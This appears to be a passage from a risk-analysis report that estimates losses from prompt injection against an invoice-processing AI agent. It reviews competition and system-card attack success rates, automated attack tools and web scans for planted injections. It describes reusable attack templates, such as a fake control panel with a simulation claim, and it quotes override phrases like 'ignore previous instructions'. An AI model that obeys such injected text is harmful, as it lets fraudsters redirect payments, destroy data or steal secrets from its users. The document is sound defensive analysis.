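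Transfer also makes losses correlated across an insurer's customers. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios each. The largest group had 63 attacks that used a fake control panel and a claim that the agent was inside a simulation, sometimes called a holodeck. With minor changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A fraudster could send such a template to hundreds of companies by changing the supplier's name and bank details.

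Four of the five templates each came from a single participant, which is further evidence against treating the attempts as independent. Broad strategies differed little in success rate by comparison. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, assigning about four to each attempt. Fake reasoning, written to look like the agent's own thoughts, had the highest ASR at 4.3%, and emotional manipulation had the lowest at 1.6%. ASR varied more between models than between strategies, although some wordings within a strategy were much more reusable than others.

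### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan held an earlier, larger contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants, with more than 62,000 successes against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants could also attack by chatting with the agent directly, and they did not have to conceal the result.

The published success rates were 27.1% of user sessions for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct attacks. A session could contain several attempts. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12.7% per session but 3.4% per attempt (62,000 of 1.8 million). The 27.1% figure therefore can't be compared with the 2026 competition's rates per attempt or used in the loss equation.

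### Developers' own figures

System cards are reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. These comparisons can't be entered in a loss equation, but they make Opus 5's rates a reasonable stand-in for Opus 5.5's on the same tests.

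For Opus 5, Anthropic reports separate rates for three surfaces, or kinds of environment in which the agent works. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Surface | Scenarios × attempts | ASR without safeguards | Scenarios breached | ASR with safeguards | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
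| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 129 × 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

For coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For browser use, Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic's browser product always runs with probes, so the 3.70% figure applies to the model without safeguards, not to the product. A company that builds its own agent should check which of these safeguards it gets before it uses the lower figures.

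The attackers also differed. The browser attacks came from professional human testers, while for coding and computer use Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. Shade practiced directly on the computer-use scenarios. For coding, it practiced on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran the resulting attacker on the new models. An attacker that practiced on Opus 5 might succeed at a rate above 0.56%.

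A model's attack success rate on one surface can't be used as an estimate for another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.45% in coding, 0.82% in computer use and 29.7% in browser use. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was much lower than Mythos 5's in browser use, at 0.93%, but higher in computer use, at 2.25%.

The computer-use result for Opus 5 has the same pattern as the invoice agent's injection test. Its ASR of 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was about 7.5%. Treating each scenario as one observation gives a standard error of 0.54 percentage points, as large as the estimate, compared with 0.14 if attempts are assumed independent. The exact 95% interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios is 0.2% to 34%.

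The browser successes were also concentrated in a few scenarios. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where attacks worked around 43% of the time. Even if those 11 were equally vulnerable, this clustering would raise the standard error to about 1.1 percentage points, from 0.5 for independent attempts. That gives a rough interval of 1.6% to 5.8% around the 3.70% success rate. Anthropic publishes no intervals with these tables.

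Anthropic also reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 28 scenarios that cover tool use, coding and computer use. Its 1,130 attacks came from a later competition, and the organizers chose ones that transferred well between models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the benchmark was a joint project with Gray Swan, AISI, CAISI and other developers.

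This benchmark is the closest of Anthropic's tests to an invoice agent, but Anthropic gives no separate rate for tool use. The attacks are also fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported a live bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out. The injection results also omit how often the agent completed the user's task while under attack.

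Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared four developers and found that OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks through connectors (links to outside services), and no results for repeated attempts. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 user tasks. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and Anthropic's benchmark results don't cover those models either. A company that uses one of them can't use its predecessor's rate instead, because rates changed so much between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

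Even figures from the same developer may not be comparable if the test has changed. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an ASR of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. A newer test gave 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8 without safeguards. The older test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, while the newer one used attacks by professionals, so the results don't show that the later model was four times as vulnerable. Both rates cover only attacks that the agent saw, because the older test counted only the attacks each model encountered and Anthropic chose environments for the newer one in which the agent always sees the attack. The exposure rate therefore has to account for the chance that an agent never opens the page containing the injection.

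### What a published zero allows

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful injections in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 2.3% of scenarios.

The bound per attempt is 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent and 2.3% if every attempt in a scenario had the same outcome. The results without safeguards suggest a design effect of at least 4, which would put the bound at about 1% or more, but the safeguards may have changed how successes cluster.

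A smaller test of the same design gives a looser upper bound. It had no successes in 720 attempts on 72 scenarios, so the bound is about 0.4% per attempt if the attempts are independent, or about 4% of scenarios.

With auto mode on, Anthropic also found no successful attacks against Opus 5 without extended thinking, Sonnet 5 in either configuration, or Mythos 5. These results are good evidence that the safeguards work across models, but they all come from the same 129 scenarios, so they can't reveal weaknesses that those scenarios don't test. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded once in 1,290 attempts in each configuration, which shows that the same safeguards can fail.

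The choice between zero and its upper bound matters for the loss estimate. Suppose the invoice agent had this test result, with the other inputs unchanged and the 50% catch rate covering only checks outside the agent. The annual injection loss would be zero at an ASR of zero, $2,300 at 0.23%, and $23,000 at 2.3%. For a central estimate, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.38% of scenarios and Laplace's rule gives 0.76%. Both rates are for an attacker with ten attempts, so they are somewhat high for a single attempt.

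### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Some vendors support their claims with a large number of automated attacks. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes a better defense. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for those that work. They ran each tool on the same 560 practice tasks, then retrained the target model to resist the successful attacks that tool had found.

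Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then tested the retrained models on 40 new tasks, using three kinds of attack that neither collection contained. In its worst result, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

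The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of four setups, which covered two models and two training methods. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone could produce a gap as large as the main setup's (19 tasks against 11) about one time in ten, and the other three setups differed by only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks are also unusually hard, because the team picked ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen model, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

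He et al. have more direct evidence that the tools reuse the same techniques. They used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task was already finished. They then reduced these descriptions to a list of basic techniques. A language model graded how fully the list explained a set of unseen attacks, from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B as it found more attacks. PISmith's score stalled or fell after the first two of nine stages. A tool the team rewarded for finding new techniques reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

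Both older tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy its diversity measures by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues consider narrow coverage a likely but unproven cause of the weaker defenses. They have not checked the automatic grader against human judgment.

*AutoPI* (2026) provides similar evidence by a different method, counting how many of a fixed list of 34 injection techniques each attack tool used successfully. On AgentDojo, the best of three existing tools succeeded with 22 techniques, and the three together succeeded with 28. One of the three succeeded in 96.9% of the scenarios in the main comparison, but it succeeded with only 21 techniques. *AutoPI*'s own tool succeeded with 31 when set to seek variety, but its developers also wrote the list.

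Like repeated runs of one scenario, reworded versions of one attack provide less statistical evidence than independent tests. Suppose a vendor reports no successes in 5,000 automated attacks. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.06%. If they were rewordings of 20 techniques, and each technique either always worked or never did, the bound would be about 14%. The appropriate bound is probably between these two figures, but it can't be determined from the vendor's count alone. The test gives no bound for techniques the tool never tried.

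The same applies to the Arena's 271,588 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates within each model and scenario, so a text with one changed word still counts as a new attempt.

Help Net Security suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques it tested, how the agent did against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished the user's task. The last question matters because an agent can resist injections by giving up on the task. One retraining method in the study by He and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B's success on ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%. An invoice agent retrained this way would have a better ASR but leave many more invoices unpaid.

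### The denominator of each rate

| Source and measure | Rate | Denominator | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues: ASR by model | 0.5% to 8.5% | Attempts on that model | Concealment usually required, outside filters off |
| Dziemian and colleagues: ASR by setting | 2.51% to 4.82% | Attempts in that setting, all models | Same |
| Dziemian and colleagues: harmful actions | About 2% (Opus 4.5), 16% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Attempts on that model | Concealment not required |
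| Dziemian and colleagues: acceptable replies | 23.7% (Opus 4.5), 53% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Attempts with a harmful action | Language model as judge |
| Dziemian and colleagues: scenarios breached | 35% (Opus 4.5) | 37 scenarios | About 320 attempts per scenario |
| Dziemian and colleagues: reruns | At least 50% (Claude and GPT models) | Selected attacks that had worked on the same model | One rerun each |
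| Dziemian and colleagues: transfer | 2.5% to 53% | Up to 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | Includes the target's own attacks |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 27.1% indirect, 5.7% direct | User sessions | Several attempts possible per session |
| Anthropic: Opus 5, coding | 0.56%, or 0.18% with probes | 8,000 attempts in 40 scenarios | Attacker practiced on earlier models |
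| Anthropic: Opus 5, computer use | 0.54%, or 0.25% with probes | 2,800 attempts in 14 scenarios | Attacker practiced on the test scenarios |
| Anthropic: Opus 5, browser use | 3.70%, or 0% with auto mode | 1,290 attempts in 129 scenarios | Professional attackers, attack always seen |
| Anthropic: Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% (Opus 5), 3.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Single attempts | Known attacks that transfer well |
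| Anthropic: Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 5), 20.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Sets of 15 attempts | Same |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.5, older browser test | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards | Attacks the model encountered | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment |
| He and colleagues: before retraining | 33.39% and 68.75% | 560 practice tasks | At least one success during the tool's training |
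| He and colleagues: after retraining | 27.5% and 47.5% | 40 hard tasks | Worst of three unseen attacks |
| *AutoPI*: highest rate for an existing tool | 96.9% | Scenarios in three AgentDojo suites | Several attempts per scenario, equal cost for each tool |

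## How success rates grow when an attacker can try again

A fraudster whose first injection fails can send another. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

ASR after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 included figures that can be used to test this formula. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces them. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first prediction is fairly close, but the second is 36 percentage points too high.

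The 4.7% figure itself should not be used in a loss equation. Gray Swan, which built the benchmark, chose attacks that had worked on several models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls them "very strong". The model's system card also has two charts, one for indirect injections and one that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, and it is unclear which one the announcement used.

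On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With these rates, the formula gives 3.0% and 38% after 15 attempts, but Anthropic reported 2.0% and 20.0%. The formula's estimates are too high in each case, and the error tends to grow with the success rate and the number of attempts.

### Easy scenarios and nearly immune ones

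Anthropic's tests with adaptive attackers show where the error comes from, because they give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These are results with extended thinking and without safeguards:

| Model and environment | ASR per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Breached scenarios if attempts were independent | Breached scenarios in the test |
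|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser use | 3.70% | 10 | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, browser use | 31.5% | 10 | 126 of 129 | 81 of 129 |

Successful attempts are concentrated in a few easy scenarios. In a scenario with success rate θ, the chance of a breach after k attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)^k. After an easy scenario has been breached, further successes there raise the share of successful attempts but don't breach any new scenarios. The average chance of a breach across scenarios is therefore lower than the formula gives when θ is the average success rate, unless all scenarios are equally easy.

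The invoice agent is an extreme case. If attacks on its weak scenario succeed 10% of the time per attempt and the other 19 scenarios are immune, the ASR after k attempts is 5% × (1 − 0.9^k), which never exceeds 5%. After 30 attempts it is 4.8%, while the formula for independent attempts gives 14%.

The independent formula is still right for an attacker who lands in a new, randomly chosen scenario on every attempt. A fraudster who tries a line in a PDF, then an email body, then a fake delivery note is closer to this than one who keeps rewriting the same line. One attempt in each of the 20 scenarios would be sure to reach the weak one and would have a 10% chance of success, compared with 4.4% for 20 attempts in one scenario picked at random.

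A safeguard's effect on one attempt can also differ from its effect on many. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, safeguards cut the single-attempt ASR of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them, a difference that one scenario out of 14 would explain. The safeguards seem to have slowed attackers down without stopping them. Safeguards helped more with Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.

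### The beta mixture

To predict the ASR after k attempts, we need to know how success rates vary between scenarios. A common choice, as in the clustered model that Bowyer and colleagues proposed, is to assume that each scenario's θ comes from a beta distribution. The chance that a random scenario withstands k attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^k over this distribution, which is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. So

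ASR after k attempts = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

A spreadsheet can calculate this as

1 − EXP(GAMMALN(β + k) + GAMMALN(α + β) − GAMMALN(β) − GAMMALN(α + β + k)).

The first attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β). If the first i attempts on a scenario have failed, the next succeeds with probability α/(α + β + i). This probability falls as i grows because a scenario where many attempts have failed is probably hard to attack.

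When k is large compared with β, the share of scenarios still unbroken is approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by 60%, whether the attacker goes from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. If attempts were independent with the same rate everywhere, the unbroken share would shrink exponentially and soon be negligible.

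Two published rates are enough to fit the two parameters. For Opus 4.5, the rates after one and ten attempts give α ≈ 1.15 and β ≈ 23.4, and the third rate can then test the fit. The table does the same for all five models in the chart that Willison reproduces:

| Model | Published ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Independent formula, 10 attempts | Independent formula, 100 attempts | Beta mixture, 100 attempts |
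|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% | 38% | 99% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3%, 41.9%, 72.4% | 53% | Over 99% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3%, 51.1%, 85.6% | 58% | Over 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6%, 58.2%, 87.8% | 74% | Over 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5%, 60.7%, 92.0% | 74% | Over 99% | 95% |

For every model, the beta mixture predicts success rates more accurately than assuming independence does, but its predictions are still too high, by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for Opus 4.5. Fitting the Opus 4.5 curve to other pairs of rates only shifts the error to a different number of attempts. A curve through the rates for one and 100 attempts gives 27.5% after ten, which is 6 points too low, while one through the rates for ten and 100 gives 7.6% after one.

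A cruder model fits the Opus 4.5 rates almost perfectly. It assumes that 37% of scenarios are immune and that each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time, which gives success rates of 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0% after one, ten and 100 attempts. The same kind of model is 10 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro after ten attempts, so it can't replace the beta mixture in general. But its fit to Opus 4.5 shows that we can infer little from three data points about larger budgets. After 1,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, the crude model predicts 63%, while the beta mixture that matches the rates for one and 100 attempts predicts 84%.

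Rounding causes a similar problem when rates are low. The beta mixture fitted to Opus 5's rates of 0.2% and 2.0% gives 5.4% after 100 attempts. But the 0.2% could have been between 0.15% and 0.25% before rounding, which would put the prediction between 4.5% and 8.4%. An analyst who wants to extrapolate should ask for the counts in each scenario.

### Extrapolating from counts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, had such counts. They studied jailbreaks, using 159 harmful requests, and treated each request much as this section treats a scenario. Their estimator has three steps:

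1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely under the beta mixture.
3. Extrapolate from the observed ASR after n attempts to a larger number N with the power law: ASR after N = 1 − (1 − ASR after n) × (n/N)^α.

Step 3 makes the curve pass through a measured point, so only its slope depends on the beta assumption. The slope is steeper when α is larger, as Feng and colleagues' formula shows, although they state the opposite at one point.

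Feng and colleagues compared the estimator with a simpler method that puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − θ)^N and averages the results. The simpler method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as immune, so its estimates tend to be too low. They tested both methods on all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request, or 15,900 per combination, to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts per request. The estimator's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

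The largest error was 6 percentage points, for an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly changes letters and capitalization. The true ASR was 88.6% under one judge, and the estimate was 82.5%. Nine of the 12 estimates were too low and two were too high. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for a loss model, and the error on the Opus 4.5 chart was an overestimate.

The average error fell with more requests as well as with more attempts per request. Using 80 of the 159 requests raised it from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. With all 159 requests, the average error was 2.3 points at 50 attempts per request and 1.3 at 200.

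Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-letter attack was less successful than a trained attack tool at first but more successful by the 15th attempt. The ranking of two agents could change in the same way, so a company that expects persistent attackers should not choose between agents on single-attempt rates alone.

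The estimator can be applied to agents by replacing requests with scenarios, but it may be less accurate for them. The lowest true ASR after 1,000 attempts in the study was 72%, and several were so close to 100% that a large error was hardly possible. An agent that resists nearly every attack provides far fewer successes to fit. Fitting the beta mixture to the invoice agent's test gives α ≈ 0.025 and β ≈ 5.4, but values of β from about 1 to 20 fit nearly as well, because all the successes are in one scenario. Jailbreaking also differs from injection because the attacker is the user, who reads every answer and can try again at once.

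### What counts as another attempt

The formulas hold only if each attempt is a fresh draw from the attacker's possible texts. Suppose one text in ten always works and the others never do. Sending ten different texts succeeds at least once 65% of the time, but sending one text ten times succeeds only 10% of the time. Language models vary enough between runs that repeating a text can help, and Feng and colleagues note that sampling more responses to the same jailbreak has worked. Against an agent, though, resending an invoice helps the attacker less than sending a new one.

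Feng and colleagues define each new attempt as a new text, a new response and a new verdict from the judge, so here too the judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts.

### Attackers who adapt

So far the attacker has drawn texts from a fixed supply. An attacker who learns from failures gets better with each attempt, and a curve fitted to a fixed set of attacks cannot measure that improvement. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defenses that rely on wording in the prompt held a standard set of injections to success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search for better injections reached success rates above 95% against both.

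Anthropic points out that real attackers are usually at a disadvantage compared with its testers, because they don't know the target deployment and every attempt makes detection more likely. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, however difficult that is. Their 90% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often fraudsters will succeed, but it is still a reason to distrust a near-zero rate from a fixed test set.

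Anthropic's reply is more convincing for an agent that a company built itself than for one it bought. If the invoice agent is a commercial product, a fraudster can subscribe to it, practice in private and send the company only the text that worked. The company then sees a single attempt with perhaps a 50% or higher chance of success, as in the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues on Claude and GPT models. If 1 in 100 of the injections that reach the invoice agent had a 50% chance and the rest had a 0.5% chance, the average ASR would be about 1.0%, and the expected injection loss would double from $5,000 to about $10,000 a year. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and none of these tests measures the real share.

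### How many attempts a fraudster gets

Detection is the easiest limit on k to put into numbers. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a probability d that the company notices and shuts the fraudster out. In a scenario with success rate θ, the chance that the fraudster succeeds before being shut out is

θ / (θ + d − θd).

With θ = 10% and d = 20%, this is 36%. Only one in 20 of the invoice agent's scenarios is weak, so the overall rate is 1.8%, about the same as for four or five attempts without detection. The company could estimate d by sending test injections that the agent resists and recording how often anyone follows them up. Blocking a sender's address counts toward d only if it ends the campaign, which it may not, because a fraudster can register another address in minutes.

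Cost is a weaker limit, since a fake invoice is cheap to send. Lack of feedback probably matters more. The fraudster learns only whether money arrives, so he can't tell whether the agent ignored the injection or followed it and was stopped by a clerk. If the company pays after 30 days, a fraudster who waits for each result before trying again gets about 12 attempts a year. Sending many versions at once is faster but makes detection more likely.

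For small k, the choice of model hardly affects the invoice agent's result:

| Attempts on one scenario | Independent formula | One weak scenario, 19 immune | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 14% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

### Counting each repeat once

The loss equation multiplies the number of exposed runs by the ASR, so k has to be the number of distinct attempts within one run. The invoice agent handles one invoice per run, so k is normally 1. A run that includes an email thread with three different injections counts once in the exposure rate and has a k of 3.

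A fraudster who comes back next week creates another exposed run, which the exposure rate already includes. Suppose that the company's ten exposed runs a year come from two fraudsters who send five invoices each, and that each fraudster keeps to one scenario. The company can count in either of two ways:

- **By run:** 10 runs at an ASR of 0.5% lead to 0.05 takeovers a year and the original expected loss of $5,000.
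- **By fraudster:** 2 fraudsters at an ASR after five attempts of 2.05% lead to 0.041 successful campaigns a year, and an expected loss of $4,100.

The second figure is lower because it counts at most one takeover per fraudster. It applies to a fraudster who stops after one success, while the first figure applies to one who continues. Multiplying the ten runs by 2.05% would count the repeats twice and give $20,500. The company should keep counting by run, because its logs record runs and it usually can't tell which invoices came from the same person.

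## How often a deployed agent meets an injection attempt

To estimate yearly loss, an analyst needs both the attack success rate (ASR) and the exposure rate, which is the number of injections the agent reads in a year. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of takeovers a year. This number is 0.1 for an agent with an ASR of 10% that reads one injection a year, and also for an agent with an ASR of 0.1% that reads 100.

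The exposure rate is the least measured input in the loss equation. A company can test its agent's ASR or its clerks' catch rate at any time, but it can measure the exposure rate only by counting real attempts. It may not notice those attempts, because a run looks normal when the agent ignores an injection. The invoice company guessed an exposure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, with a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The best public data cover web pages, which many agents read but the invoice agent does not.

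### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected typical injection phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", from earlier research and reports, and swapped in synonyms to make a list of 3,963 phrases.

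The phrases matched 27,860 passages. Many were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches by hand, labeling similar ones as a group. They kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system, except in HTTP headers (technical fields that a server sends with a page), where the team accepted every match.

That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 of every million pages and 11 of every million hosts. The affected hosts averaged 34 such pages each, because a site's operator can easily add the same text to every page. Operators were responsible for 81% of the injections. Ordinary users, writing in places like comment sections, contributed only 1.8%, but their injections appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts.

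To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers. They found these cases by searching directly for injection phrases, so the extra cases have no denominator for calculating a rate. The 15,387 injections in the combined set followed 363 templates, and 54 of them accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 injections, told the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

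| Purpose | Injections | Pages | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 7,311 | Output nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 3,358 | Do not train on this text |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | Include a code word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | Recommend this product or job candidate |
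| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the people who wrote the injections seem to want to annoy AI companies, stop them from copying a site's content, or catch bots that fill in forms. Apart from the 13 attempts at data theft, the most dangerous group is 157 injections in the disruption row that contain commands, for example to delete a database.

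The count is a lower bound because the search could not find injections that used unfamiliar wording, were written in most other languages, or appeared inside images or behind a login. It also missed any site that shows its injection only to AI agents and sends an ordinary page to Common Crawl. A careful fraudster has good reason to avoid phrases that filters look for, so the search probably missed a larger share of the serious attacks than of the jokes.

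Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow these injections. They picked 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarize the page containing each one, with the page supplied in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. When the models received only the page's plain text, they followed the injection in 3.9% of trials. The rate was 1.1% for HTML and for a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% for the server's raw response. Plain text is riskier because it lacks the markup that shows a passage is hidden from human readers. The low rate for raw responses is partly misleading, since about a quarter of those trials ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model.

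The three smallest models complied most often, at 8% on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed-source models, one of them GPT-5.4, complied in 5 of 800 trials across all formats. None of the models had tools, so the tests don't measure how often an agent would go on to take a harmful action.

### Later scans and other channels

Google searched several snapshots of the same archive, used its Gemini model to sort the matches and checked the results by hand. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, and the increase could easily be chance if it was from 25 cases to 33 rather than from 2,500 to 3,300. The malicious cases were mostly simple experiments or pranks by individual site owners, with few of the advanced techniques that security researchers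 had published.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares Google's results with those of Forcepoint, a security company that found several injections aimed at agents with access to payments. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools.

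Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from its own monitoring. One page had hidden text instructing agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another, a scam advertisement, contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad checker. Of everything Unit 42 detected, 28.6% aimed at irrelevant output, 14.2% at destroying data and 6.2% at unauthorized transactions. Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages it examined, so converting these shares into an exposure rate requires a total from another source.

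A more recent scan, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), covered only HTTP headers. Among 217 million responses, it found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. At least one demanded the answer "meow", and another came from a honeypot, a trap researchers set up to study agents, according to ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. Khodayari and colleagues counted over 5,400 header injections in Common Crawl, but they counted each page separately, and one site can send the same header with thousands of pages.

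Andrews's company, Signals Corps, also checked llms.txt files, which sites publish for AI systems to read. It found injection attempts on 2 of 113,457 sites, or 18 per million. This is close to the earlier figure of 11 hosts per million, but the exact 95% interval runs from 2 to 64 per million.

There are no comparable figures for email, support tickets or private code repositories, because a public web archive doesn't contain them. Surveys count organizations instead of messages. TechInformed reports a finding from the security company Proofpoint that 67% of organizations with an AI-related incident had seen threat activity in email. An organization that received one malicious email counts the same as one that received thousands, and the threats may not have been prompt injections. Some email filters now quarantine messages that contain injected instructions, so their vendors could in principle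 publish a rate per message.

### From pages to runs

If a share q of pages contains an injection and an agent reads n randomly chosen pages per run, then

exposure rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

For an agent that reads 20 pages per run, a q of 8 per million gives an exposure rate of 0.016%, or about 1 run in 6,200. At 100,000 runs a year, 16 runs would be exposed. The number is much smaller if we count only injections that could directly cause a serious loss:

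| Injections counted | Pages per million | Exposure rate | Exposed runs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those found by Khodayari and colleagues | 8.1 | 1 in 6,200 | 16 |
| Unauthorized transactions, if Unit 42's share of 6.2% applied to them | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Data theft and dangerous commands found by Khodayari and colleagues | 0.13 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.25 |

The middle row is rough because it combines a share from one source with a total from another. The last row slightly overstates what the search found because it includes some pages from Censys and Shodan, but it leaves out everything the search missed.

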